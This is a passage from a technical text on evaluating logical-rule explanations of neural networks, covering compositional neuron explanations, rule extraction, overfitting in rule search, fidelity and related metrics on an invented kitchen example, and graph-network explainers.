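A threshold at the top 0.5% ignores most of a neuron's activity. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, use a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then search for a three-concept formula for each range. To reduce the computation, they estimate an upper limit on each formula's score and calculate the exact score only for promising candidates. This cut the average number of exact calculations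 per neuron from 39,656 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

The average overlap fell steadily from 0.27 in the lowest range to 0.09 in the highest, but the formulas with high scores were the least informative. Labels in the lowest range were typically unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred from neuron to neuron. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, every range received labels of this kind. They therefore classed ranges with such labels as unspecialised. In the trained ResNet-18, these made up 93% of the lowest ranges, 37% of the second lowest and about 1% of the middle ones.

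Large masks can overlap by chance. If a neuron is active on half of the pixels and a formula is true on another, unrelated half, their expected overlap, measured as intersection over union, is one third. A score of 0.27 for large masks can therefore be weaker evidence than a score of 0.09 for small ones. The untrained network shows which formulas the search returns when the network has learned nothing.

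The range also affects what the neuron appears to detect. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, while another responded to windmills, closets or amusement parks depending on the range. La Rosa and colleagues judged by eye that about 85% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts somewhere across the five ranges, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% using only the highest activations. Both figures are subjective, but a rule such as "the neuron detects streets" should still specify the range of activations it covers.

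### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search discards a formula that scores poorly at two concepts, even if a third would have made it the best. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* describes a search that avoids this. For each unfinished formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the best score that extending the formula can achieve. It drops a formula if its upper limit is below another formula's lower limit. On the most demanding data set, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than ordinary beam search.

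There, a beam search that kept five formulas failed to return the optimal explanation for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. These figures include ties, where the beam search and the optimal search found formulas with equal scores but different connections between the concepts. Without the ties, beam search missed a higher score for roughly 7%, 23% and 28% of neurons. Where the searches disagreed, the average loss in score was small. In the ResNet, for example, beam search averaged 0.073 instead of 0.077.

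Formulas with similar scores can still be different rules. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", which scored 0.036, while the optimal formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", scored 0.040. They give different results for every sink that isn't white. In another case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These two tied because they differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the data set has none.

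The guarantee covers only formulas built by adding one concept at a time. Each such formula is equivalent to a decision list, which checks concepts in order until one settles the answer. In "(oven AND sink) OR fridge", fridge was added last and its presence alone makes the formula true, so the list checks it first. No single concept can settle the answer in "(oven AND sink) OR (fridge AND worktop)", so neither search can find that formula, however well it scores.

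### Changing the vocabulary

The searches above also cover only concepts that people have marked. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* replaces the human masks with those of a segmentation model, which can mark the regions that match any list of words. On photographs with human annotations, the resulting formulas scored about as well as those from human masks, and slightly better in the highest range (0.079 versus 0.070).

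The two methods had similar scores but did not always produce the same formulas. From the lowest range to the highest, they shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels. Some differences were only in wording, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. Others involved concepts that seldom or never appeared together. An investigator who used only one set of masks would not have known that nearly half of the labels in the highest range depended on which masks were used.

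The choice of photographs matters just as much. When a network trained only to recognise bird species ran on photographs of general scenes, one neuron's best match included "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328. That is twice the score of unit 483's formula, even though pool tables have nothing to do with recognising birds.

The open-vocabulary method also lets a person look at a neuron's activations, add a missing concept such as "shop window" and search again. According to the paper, this is safe because the search leaves out any added concept that doesn't raise the score. This keeps additions from lowering the score on the photographs being searched, but each round gives the search another chance to overfit to them.

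### Trees, logic networks and logic programs

Other methods search for a rule that predicts the network's decision. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, queries the network to grow a decision tree whose questions can take the "at least m of n" form. When few real examples reach a branch, TREPAN generates artificial ones that match all the answers leading there and labels them with the network's outputs. It produced the heart-disease and promoter trees described earlier, where generating examples was easy because the inputs were already lists of features. For the kitchen rule, each query would need a realistic photograph with a chosen combination of objects.

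Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, train a network so that its rules come out short. The network receives concepts as inputs. For each class, γⱼ is the sum of the absolute weights leaving concept j, and the concept's share of the total importance is

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the shares differ. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the entropy of these shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is lowest when one concept has all the importance. After training, the method drops every concept whose share is less than half of the largest, rounds the rest to 0 or 1, and records the network's answer for each combination in the data. Each combination with the answer "yes" gives a conjunction. The method joins the most common ones with OR for as long as this improves accuracy on a validation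 set.

The rules' fidelity was 79.1% for predicting survival in intensive care, 90.9% for classifying democracies, 99.6% for odd and even digits and 99.9% for bird species. Barbiero and colleagues trained these networks to rely on few concepts, so the figures are weak evidence of how well such rules would describe an ordinary classifier.

The digit task also shows that a high-fidelity rule can have rivals that fit the data equally well. The extracted rule for "odd" joins one, three, five, seven and nine with exclusive OR, which Barbiero and colleagues count as the logically correct answer. Ten digit concepts have 1,024 combinations, but each image contains one digit, so correct labels produce only ten of them. On those ten, exclusive and ordinary OR give the same output. More generally, a rule in disjunctive normal form returns "no" for any combination that none of its conjunctions covers,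 even if that combination was missing from the data.

Inductive logic programming searches for first-order rules. Rabold and colleagues applied it to networks that distinguish normal faces from faces with rearranged features. Probes on the activations located the eyes, nose and mouth, and a program converted their positions into facts such as "the nose is above the mouth". The learning program Aleph then took one positive example at a time, wrote the most specific rule that covered it, and searched for a more general version that excluded the negative examples. For the network VGG16, Aleph produced the rule that a picture is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose.

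This rule matched VGG16 on 99.6% of 1,998 images, and the rules for two other networks matched theirs on 99.05% and 99.75%. AlexNet's rule was different. It required the third part to be above both the nose and the mouth, and to the left of the nose. But each network classified more than 99% of the images correctly, so any two of them agree on at least 98%, and AlexNet's rule must match VGG16 on at least 97%. The difference between the rules therefore doesn't show that the networks work differently. Rabold and colleagues could have compared the rules more directly by scoring each one on all three networks.

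Leite and colleagues applied inductive learning to probed concepts in their train classifiers, using three sets of concepts. The average fidelities ranged from 94.6% to 99.8%. With concepts for whole trains, the theory for type A was "war train OR empty train". With concepts for wagons, it became "(passenger car OR no freight wagon) AND (reinforced car OR no passenger car)". The second rule is true only when the train has both a passenger car and a reinforced car, which is essentially a war train, or when it has neither a passenger car nor a freight wagon, which is essentially an empty train. Expanding the definitions before comparing rules helps avoid treating equivalent rules as rivals.

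### Fresh data for a rule found by search

A rule's score on the data used to find it is too high on average, because the search selected the rule for that score. Suppose a program tries 1,000 rules on 200 photographs, and each rule's true fidelity is 80%. Each rule's measured fidelity will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the rules' errors are independent, the best rule will score about 89% on these photographs but only about 80% on new ones. Real candidate rules resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but a beam search tries many more than 1,000.

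The remedy is to divide the photographs into three parts, one for training the detectors, one for finding the rule and one for testing it. Each photograph should stay whole, because neighbouring pixels in one image are far from independent. All photographs of the same room should also stay in the same part. Choosing a threshold, a range of activations or an extra concept is part of finding the rule, so it must happen before anyone looks at the test part. The same applies to an expert's rule if the expert chose it after seeing how several versions scored.

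Rabold and colleagues took the 100 images for their rule search from the network's 1,998 test images, and apparently measured fidelity on all 1,998. The overlap hardly matters here, because VGG16's rule disagreed with the network on only eight images, which puts its fidelity on the other 1,898 at 99.58% or higher. With a lower score or a larger search set, the same overlap could hide a serious loss of fidelity on images outside the search set.

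Testing on new photographs from the same source guards against chance results, but the new photographs won't add combinations that the source lacks. If no dining room in the collection has a ball pit, none in a randomly chosen test set will either.

### Listing the rivals

Some rivals are simpler than the proposed rule. For the kitchen rule, the list of rivals should include "never a kitchen", each concept alone, and every formula made by dropping a concept. If "kitchen if fridge" scores almost as well on fresh photographs, the evidence for "oven AND sink" is weak.

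The closest rivals differ from the rule in one concept combination. They are easy to generate by reversing one row of the truth table at a time:

| Combination with the output reversed | Rival rule: kitchen if... |
|---|---|
| none of the three | there is a fridge, or oven and sink are both present or both absent |
| oven only | oven OR fridge |
| sink only | sink OR fridge |
| oven and sink | fridge |
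| fridge only | at least two of the three are present |
| oven and fridge | there is a sink (if there is an oven) or a fridge (if there is no oven) |
| sink and fridge | there is an oven (if there is a sink) or a fridge (if there is no sink) |
| all three | either "oven AND sink" or "fridge" is true, but not both |

Several of these rules are as plausible as the original. "At least two of the three" is arguably a better definition of a kitchen, and it differs from the original rule only for a room with a fridge and neither of the other two objects. The table therefore also lists the photographs to collect. If k of the eight combinations of objects are missing from the collection, 2ᵏ truth tables fit the data equally well. With two missing, for example, no score can separate the four rules that fit.

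Ten concepts would give 1,024 rivals of this kind, too many to examine one by one. The investigator can start with combinations that are rare in the data but likely to come up when the network is used. The runners-up from the search can also serve as rivals, since a beam search that keeps ten formulas has already found nine with similar scores.

Other rivals use concepts that the rule doesn't mention, such as the fitted cupboards or vertical rails in earlier examples. Repeating the search without "oven", "sink" and "fridge" may find some of them. If a rule about cupboards and tiles then does as well as the kitchen rule, the investigator needs photographs that contain one set of objects without the other.

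A rival formula can also have the same truth table as the proposed rule, as "(oven OR fridge) AND (sink OR fridge)" does. Barbiero and colleagues recommend simplifying equivalent formulas with a standard algorithm, which reduces "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)" to "nose". Equivalent formulas count as one rule for predicting outputs, so simplifying them loses nothing for that purpose. But the investigator should keep both versions if the claim is about the network's intermediate steps.

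## Scoring agreement on ordinary inputs

The investigator runs the network on fresh photographs, applies the proposed rule and its alternatives to the same photographs, and compares each rule's answers with the network's. Several formulas turn this comparison into a score. A rule can do well on most of them and still fail badly on one combination of concepts.

### A thousand photographs

The data below are invented. People checked each of 1,000 photographs for the three objects without error. The classifier returned "kitchen" for 335 of the photographs.

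| Oven | Sink | Fridge | Photographs | Network returns "kitchen" | Agreement with the kitchen rule | Agreement with "oven OR fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 600 | 12 | 98% | 98% |
| yes | no | no | 20 | 14 | 30% | 70% |
| no | yes | no | 60 | 6 | 90% | 90% |
| no | no | yes | 40 | 34 | 85% | 85% |
| yes | yes | no | 120 | 114 | 95% | 95% |
| yes | no | yes | 20 | 19 | 95% | 95% |
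| no | yes | yes | 40 | 37 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 | 99 | 99% | 99% |

The two rules differ only in the second row. The kitchen rule returns "not kitchen" for all 20 photographs in that row, while the network returned "kitchen" for 14 of them. With imperfect detectors, false detections could easily outnumber the real examples in such a small row.

### The formulas

Each photograph falls into one of four groups. For the kitchen rule, the counts are:

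| | Network: kitchen | Network: not kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule: kitchen** | a = 303 | b = 17 |
| **Rule: not kitchen** | c = 32 | d = 648 |

The usual measures combine these counts in different ways, and each one leaves something out:

| Measure | Formula | Kitchen rule | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | (a + d) / 1,000 | 0.951 | how common each answer is |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 0.947 | the network's kitchens that the rule misses |
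| Recall | a / (a + c) | 0.904 | the kitchens that the rule wrongly predicts |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | a / (a + b + c) | 0.861 | photographs that both call "not kitchen" |
| Cohen's kappa | (p − e) / (1 − e) | 0.889 | which combinations the disagreements come from |
| Row average | mean agreement over the eight rows | 0.856 | how common each combination is |

Precision and recall here measure how well the proposed rule predicts the network's output, so the photographs' correct labels are not used. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) notes that some studies of neurons do the reverse, using the neuron to predict the concept. Reversing the roles swaps precision and recall, so anyone reporting them has to state which convention they used.

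An investigator can easily measure only recall or only precision by accident. Checking whether the photographs that the network labels as kitchens satisfy the rule measures recall, and the useless rule "always a kitchen" has a perfect recall of 1. Running the network on photographs that satisfy the rule measures precision, which can be high for a rule that predicts "kitchen" only in the clearest cases.

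IoU is the overlap score from the neuron searches, applied to whole photographs instead of pixels. Another common measure, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), or 0.925 for the kitchen rule. F1 always rises with IoU, so both give the same ranking of rules and comparing rules on one is enough.

Cohen's kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), corrects fidelity for agreement by chance. Here p is the fidelity and e is the agreement we would expect if the rule and the network answered independently, each at its actual rate. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The rule returns "kitchen" for 32% of the photographs and the network for 33.5%. If they were independent, both would return "kitchen" on 0.32 × 0.335 = 10.7% of photographs and "not kitchen" on 0.68 × 0.665 = 45.2%, so e is 0.559. The kitchen rule's fidelity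 exceeds e by 0.392, out of a possible 0.441, which gives a kappa of 0.889.

### Baselines and rivals

None of these scores means much without the scores of simpler rules:

| Rule | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | Kappa | IoU | Row average | Worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven OR fridge | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.906 | 0.70 |
| the kitchen rule | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.30 |
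| at least two of the three | 0.923 | 0.961 | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.777 | 0.768 | 0.15 |
| oven | 0.897 | 0.946 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.08 |
| fridge | 0.843 | 0.945 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.546 | 0.743 | 0.05 |
| never a kitchen | 0.665 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.314 | 0.01 |

Always predicting "not a kitchen" matches the network on two thirds of the photographs, and using "oven" alone as the rule matches it on almost 90%. Reporting only the kitchen rule's 95.1% would make the full formula look more necessary than it is.

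"Oven OR fridge" scores higher than the kitchen rule on every measure except precision. The gap is 0.008 in fidelity, 0.05 in the row average and 0.40 in the worst row, although all three gaps come from the same 20 photographs. Those photographs make up 2% of the weight in fidelity and one eighth in the row average.

The two measures can also rank rules in opposite orders. "Oven" has a higher fidelity than "fridge" but a lower row average. It fails on two uncommon combinations, a fridge alone and a fridge with a sink, while "fridge" fails mainly on the common combination of an oven and a sink. Fidelity on a representative sample is the better measure for predicting the classifier's output in ordinary homes. The row average is more useful for finding out which formula the network follows, because a rule specifies an output for every row.

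The row average is less reliable when some rows have few photographs, however. In a row of 20, one photograph changes the agreement by five percentage points, so the 0.30 and the 0.70 need confidence intervals and, ideally, more photographs of lone ovens. A row with no photographs has no score, so the investigator should report how many of the possible rows the average includes.

Adding easy photographs raises some measures much more than others. Suppose we add 9,000 photographs of forests and beaches that contain none of the three objects, and the network returns "not kitchen" for all of them. Fidelity rises from 0.951 to 0.995 for the kitchen rule and from 0.665 to 0.967 for "never a kitchen". Kappa rises from 0.889 to 0.923, so correcting for chance agreement doesn't remove the effect. The row average rises only from 0.856 to 0.858, and IoU stays at 0.861 because it excludes photographs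 that the rule and the network both label "not kitchen".

### The best score the concepts allow

The kitchen rule disagrees with the network on 49 photographs. Some of these disagreements may come from the formula, and others from concepts the rule lacks. We can separate the two by computing the best score any formula over the same concepts could reach.

All photographs in a row have the same three truth values, so a rule must give them all the same output. It agrees with the network most often if that output is the network's more common answer in the row. The number of photographs that get the more common answer is 588 + 14 + 54 + 34 + 114 + 19 + 37 + 99 = 959. No rule over these three concepts can therefore have a fidelity above 0.959 on this data set, and "oven OR fridge" achieves 0.959 because it gives the more common answer in every row.

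Of the kitchen rule's 49 disagreements, 8 come from its formula and 41 would remain under any formula that uses the same concepts. To remove those 41, the investigator would have to add a concept such as "fitted cupboards" or define an existing one more finely, for instance by separating kitchen sinks from washbasins. In real data, some of the 41 might come from detector error instead.

A ceiling measured this way is too high when rows contain few photographs, because the network's answer for the only photograph in a row is always that row's majority answer. Ten concepts give 1,024 rows, so 1,000 photographs could produce a ceiling close to 100% even if the concepts were irrelevant. One can correct this by finding each row's majority answer on one half of the photographs and measuring agreement on the other half.

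Researchers study the same ceiling under the name of completeness. Kůr and colleagues, who take the idea from work by Yeh and colleagues in 2020, define the model completeness error as

MCE = inf over η of RMSE(f, η ∘ C)

where f is the network, C turns an input into its concept representations, and η is any permitted function from those representations to an output. RMSE is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between two outputs. The infimum, written inf, is the smallest error that the possible choices of η can reach or approach.

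A logical rule is one choice of η. If the rule and the network both return 0 or 1, their squared difference is 0 when they agree and 1 when they disagree, so the squared RMSE equals 1 minus the fidelity. The RMSE is √0.049 = 0.221 for the kitchen rule and √0.041 = 0.202 for "oven OR fridge". Allowing η to return intermediate values, such as 0.70 for a lone oven, lowers the RMSE to 0.192, but a logical rule can return only 0 or 1.

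Trying every η is impossible for a large model, but Kůr and colleagues prove a limit that avoids the search:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

The reconstruction error (RE) measures how far the activations rebuilt from the concepts are from the originals. The fidelity error (FE) measures how much the network's output changes when its later layers run on the rebuilt activations. L is the largest factor by which those layers can magnify a difference in activations. If the reconstruction is exact, the concepts must contain everything the output depends on.

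The limit holds in only one direction, because a poor reconstruction may lose details that the output doesn't depend on. It also applies to any representation the detectors supply, whether graded scores or whole vectors. The experiments with random concepts showed that such scores can contain far more information than whether a concept is present. A set of concepts can therefore be complete in this sense and still have a low ceiling once its values are rounded to 0 and 1.

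### Graded outputs

All the measures in the kitchen example need a yes or no from the network, but a classifier also returns a probability for "kitchen", and a neuron has an activation. The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC, is one way to use these values without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph that satisfies the rule has a higher value than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as one half.

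Suppose three photographs that satisfy the rule have values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that don't have values of 0.5 and 0.1. In five of the six pairs with one photograph from each group, the photograph that satisfies the rule has the higher value, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random values would give 0.5 on average.

AUC depends only on the order of the values, so it does not measure whether the network's decisions match the rule. If the network gave a probability of 0.30 to every photograph that satisfies the rule and 0.10 to every other, the AUC would be 1. But if the network returns "kitchen" only when the probability is above one half, it would never return "kitchen" for any of these photographs.

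Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, use AUC to find formulas for neurons. Their method, INVERT, uses the same kind of beam search as Mu and Andreas, but with labels for whole images instead of pixel masks. A search for the kitchen rule would also need whole-image labels. Their main experiments used 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The images covered 1,000 classes, with 50 images each, and 473 broader categories such as "motor vehicle".

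The formula with the highest AUC usually contained a single class, so it covered very few images. To get broader formulas, Bykov and colleagues set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, broader formulas had lower AUCs. "Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.960 and covered 0.3% of the images. A formula for trucks and recreational vehicles except pickups scored 0.923 and covered 0.7%, and one for public transport and motor vehicles except cars scored 0.823 and covered 1.6%.

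Even with an AUC of 0.960, most of the images that strongly activate the neuron could fail to satisfy the first formula, because the formula covers only about 150 of the 50,000 images. An AUC of this size is compatible with the neuron exceeding a threshold on 90% of those 150 images and 10% of the rest, which is about 135 images that satisfy the formula and 4,985 that don't.

INVERT also includes a significance test. AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney U test, which tests whether two groups of values come from the same distribution. Bykov and colleagues use the test to compare the neuron's activations on images that satisfy the formula with its activations on images that don't. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's explanations had p-values below 0.005.

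The test is useful for rejecting a formula proposed in advance, but passing it is weak evidence for a formula found by search. If a neuron's activations were random, each class would have a 0.25% chance of an AUC high enough for a two-sided p-value below 0.005. With 1,000 classes, about nine in ten random neurons would have at least one class that passes. The best class for such a neuron would typically have an AUC of about 0.63, so a score of 0.960 is far too high to be luck. The AUC itself and a test on fresh images are better evidence of this than the p-value.

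Even a valid p-value would show only that the formula and the neuron are related. The formula "fridge" would easily pass such a test on the kitchen data, although it misses 44% of the inputs the network classifies as kitchens.

Bykov and colleagues found a real case of a missing concept in a ResNet-18 neuron that no formula over the original labels could have described properly. Its best label was "African chameleon" until they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The best label then became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three most strongly connected to the class "carton".

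### Which measures notice a wrong explanation

Many metrics are in use, so Oikarinen and colleagues tested and compared 18 of them. They wrote the evaluations from 19 earlier studies in one notation, each as a comparison between a list of neuron activations and a list of concept labels for the same inputs.

The opening example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is 1 for the correct label, "pet", but also for "animal", which is too general. Precision is 1 for "pet", but also for "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Of these three measures, only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than every other label.

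They turned this example into two sanity checks, which both start from the correct concept for a neuron. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the concept's positive labels, and the extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the concept is twice as common. A good metric should give the damaged concept a lower score in both tests. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. This must hold for both real neurons in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

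The table shows the share of real neurons for which some of the metrics noticed the damage:

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (the equivalent of fidelity) | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails on missing labels |
| AUC as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails on missing labels |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails on extra labels |
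| AUC with the roles reversed | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails on extra labels |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve also passed. The second measure resembles AUC, but it is computed from precision and recall as the threshold changes, so it accounts for how rare the positives are.

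Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. If a rule matches a neuron perfectly, with both positive on a share q of the images, deleting half of the rule's positives lowers fidelity by only q/2, and doubling them lowers it by q. When q is 0.1%, these losses are 0.0005 and 0.001, too small for fidelity to pass either test. INVERT's AUC loses only about 0.00025 when half the positive labels are missing, because the remaining positive images still rank at the top and the mislabelled ones are a tiny fraction of the negatives. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both tests, however small q is.

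Oikarinen and colleagues didn't include Cohen's kappa, but the same arithmetic applies to it. For a rare concept, kappa falls from 1 to about 0.67 in both tests, so it would pass the version with perfect neurons.

Even a good metric can give misleading results if the test images are poorly chosen. To reduce labelling, some studies evaluate an explanation on a mixture of the most strongly activating inputs and random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on 25 inputs of each kind, it detected extra labels for only 60.3% of neurons instead of 99.9%. The neuron was active on too many of the inputs, so correlation behaved like recall. Testing the kitchen rule mostly on images that the network classifies as kitchens would have the same effect.

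A second experiment used neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairings above the others, with a maximum score of 1. Correlation scored highest (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), the area under the precision–recall curve (0.841), and IoU and F1 (0.814 each). INVERT's AUC scored 0.757, accuracy 0.722 and recall 0.672. Precision scored 0.804 even though it fails a sanity check, so failing a check doesn't always make a metric much worse in practice. Cosine similarity also has a weakness, since adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the score.

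The comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues isolates the metric better than the one by Bykov and colleagues, whose results appear to conflict with it. Bykov and colleagues also tested output neurons with known classes. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT identified the class correctly for 73.2% to 86.9% of neurons, while Network Dissection, which uses IoU, did so for 19.1% to 19.7%. But the two methods differed in more than the metric. Network Dissection needs pixel masks, which Bykov and colleagues had to make from the rectangular boxes around objects, even though these output neurons return one number for the whole image. In two segmentation networks, which return a value for every pixel, the methods performed almost equally (98.8% against 95.1% in one, and 95.2% for both in the other).

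Passing the sanity checks is not enough for a rule over several concepts, because the checks damage labels at random across the whole data set, whereas a wrong formula fails on particular combinations of concepts. Suppose a rule is wrong on only one combination, which has a single photograph among the 1,000. Its IoU would be about 0.997, but its row average would be 0.875. When one answer is rare, IoU, kappa or correlation can replace fidelity as the overall score, but the investigator also needs the row scores.

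### Fidelity in rules for graph networks

Researchers who extract logical rules from graph neural networks disagree about what fidelity should measure. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The concepts are subgraphs, or smaller graphs within the input, so a rule might be "harmful if the molecule contains a nitro group AND a ring of six carbon atoms". In each layer of the network, every node updates its activations using those of its neighbours, a process called message passing.

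The dispute begins with GLGExplainer, a method introduced in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022). A separate program, the local explainer, first picks out the part of each graph that mattered most for the network's output. GLGExplainer groups these parts into clusters, treats each cluster as a concept and learns a formula over the clusters. Azzolin and colleagues report high fidelity, but add that it depends on the quality of the local explanations. If the clusters contain nothing that distinguishes the classes, no formula over them can match the network. Azzolin and colleagues therefore suggest that fidelity could measure how good the local explanations are. That would work only if the formula is close to the best one for its concepts, which could be checked against the ceiling.

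A cluster is a group of activation patterns, so making the formula readable requires replacing each cluster with a typical subgraph. In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) tested how this replacement affects the score. On a set of artificial graphs, GLGExplainer's fidelity was 0.48 when they detected concepts by cluster, but 0.00 when they counted a concept as present only if the graph contained the displayed subgraph. On Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, fidelity fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They also failed to reproduce GLGExplainer's published results, and cite a leak of test data in the original Mutagenicity experiment as one reason.

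GraphTrail uses computation trees as concepts. A node's computation tree lists everything that can reach the node through the network's rounds of message passing, and it determines the node's final activations. GraphTrail picks the trees that contribute most to the network's performance, then searches for a short formula over them with AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR. The GraphTrail paper reports a fidelity of 0.87 on the artificial graphs and 0.72 on Mutagenicity. But people can't easily read computation trees either, so for each tree GraphTrail displays a common subgraph that produces it.

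Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, raise the same objection against both earlier methods. They propose "data-grounded fidelity", which scores the formula using the subgraphs that the reader sees. The table compares it with fidelity on each method's internal concepts, in per cent:

| Data set | GLGExplainer, internal | GLGExplainer, displayed | GraphTrail, internal | GraphTrail, displayed | LogicXGNN, displayed |
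|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial graphs | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP (molecules that may enter the brain) | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 (molecules tested against cancer) | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB (actors who appear together) | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

For the three data sets that both teams used, the internal scores are close to those Armgaan and colleagues published, except for GLGExplainer's on the artificial graphs. The teams disagree mainly about which concepts to score. According to Geng and colleagues, Armgaan and colleagues accept that GraphTrail sometimes displays impossible molecules, such as a ring that contains a hydrogen atom, but say this doesn't affect fidelity because fidelity is calculated using the trees.

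As with human labels and probes in the oven example, the two scores test different rules, one about what the graph contains and one about what the network represents. Each rule should be published with its own score. A chemist who reads "nitro group AND carbon ring" will look for those groups in a molecule, so the score reported with that rule should come from checking molecules for those groups.

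The size of the drops is harder to interpret, because data-grounded fidelity changes other things too. Each class has its own rule, and a prediction counts as correct only if the right class's rule is true and the other is false. The formula also weights the graphs by class:

data-grounded fidelity = Σ w × (1 if the rule and the network agree, otherwise 0) / Σ w

where both sums run over the test graphs, and w is larger for graphs in the class that the network returns less often. If the weights balance two classes exactly, a rule that always returns the same class scores 50%. That is GraphTrail's score on BBBP, where none of its displayed subgraphs was chemically valid. The rule matched nothing and assigned every molecule to one class. Its fall from 97.2% to 50.0% therefore combines a change of concepts with a change of weights. Geng and colleagues could have separated the two by also reporting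 the unweighted score for the displayed subgraphs.

Part of the drop also comes from a programming error. GraphTrail's code for turning trees into subgraphs assumes that two lists of nodes are in the same order, and a comment in the code marks this assumption as incorrect. Fixing the error would presumably raise GraphTrail's displayed scores. Geng and colleagues overstate the problem on Mutagenicity. They call every displayed subgraph invalid in their introduction, but report in a later table that 61.9% are valid.

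The comparison favours LogicXGNN in two ways. It can detect a concept by a matching subgraph or by a learned condition on the atoms and bonds, while the older methods can use only the subgraph. Geng and colleagues also report its best result across several rule lengths, which inflates the score if they chose the length using the test graphs. Still, its lead of more than 35 percentage points on BBBP and IMDB is probably too large for these advantages to explain. Geng and colleagues don't report internal fidelity for LogicXGNN, so its drop is unknown.

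These papers also show why the baselines should include a constant rule, which predicts the same class for every input. On the artificial graphs, LogicXGNN scored 100% for two types of network, and GraphTrail's published fidelity for one of those types was 1.00. But Geng and colleagues report that both networks were correct on exactly 47.5% of the graphs in this two-class task. The most likely explanation is that each network assigned every graph to the same class. If so, a constant rule would also have scored 100% without using any concepts.

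Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that two different subgraphs can produce the same computation trees, so replacing one with the other in a formula leaves the internal fidelity unchanged. A formula that displays only one of them as a readable concept is too narrow, because the network treats both alike. Scoring the displayed subgraphs would reveal this if the test graphs contain both.

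## Changing the concepts in the input

A set of ordinary photographs rarely includes every combination of concepts. A home with an oven nearly always has a sink close by, so only 20 of the 1,000 photographs in the kitchen example showed an oven alone. Rules with more concepts leave more combinations missing, since a truth table for ten concepts has 1,024 rows. To learn what the network does in the missing rows, the investigator has to deliberately obtain inputs for them.

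### Filling the truth table

| Method | How to get an oven without a sink or fridge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | photograph showrooms, bakeries and workshops | slow, and such rooms are unusual in other ways |
| Editing | erase the sink from a kitchen, or paste an oven into another room | the rest of the room stays as it was |
| Masking | blur everything except the oven | the result looks like nothing in the training data |
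| Generating | prompt an image generator for a room with only an oven | the generator may add a sink or a whole kitchen |

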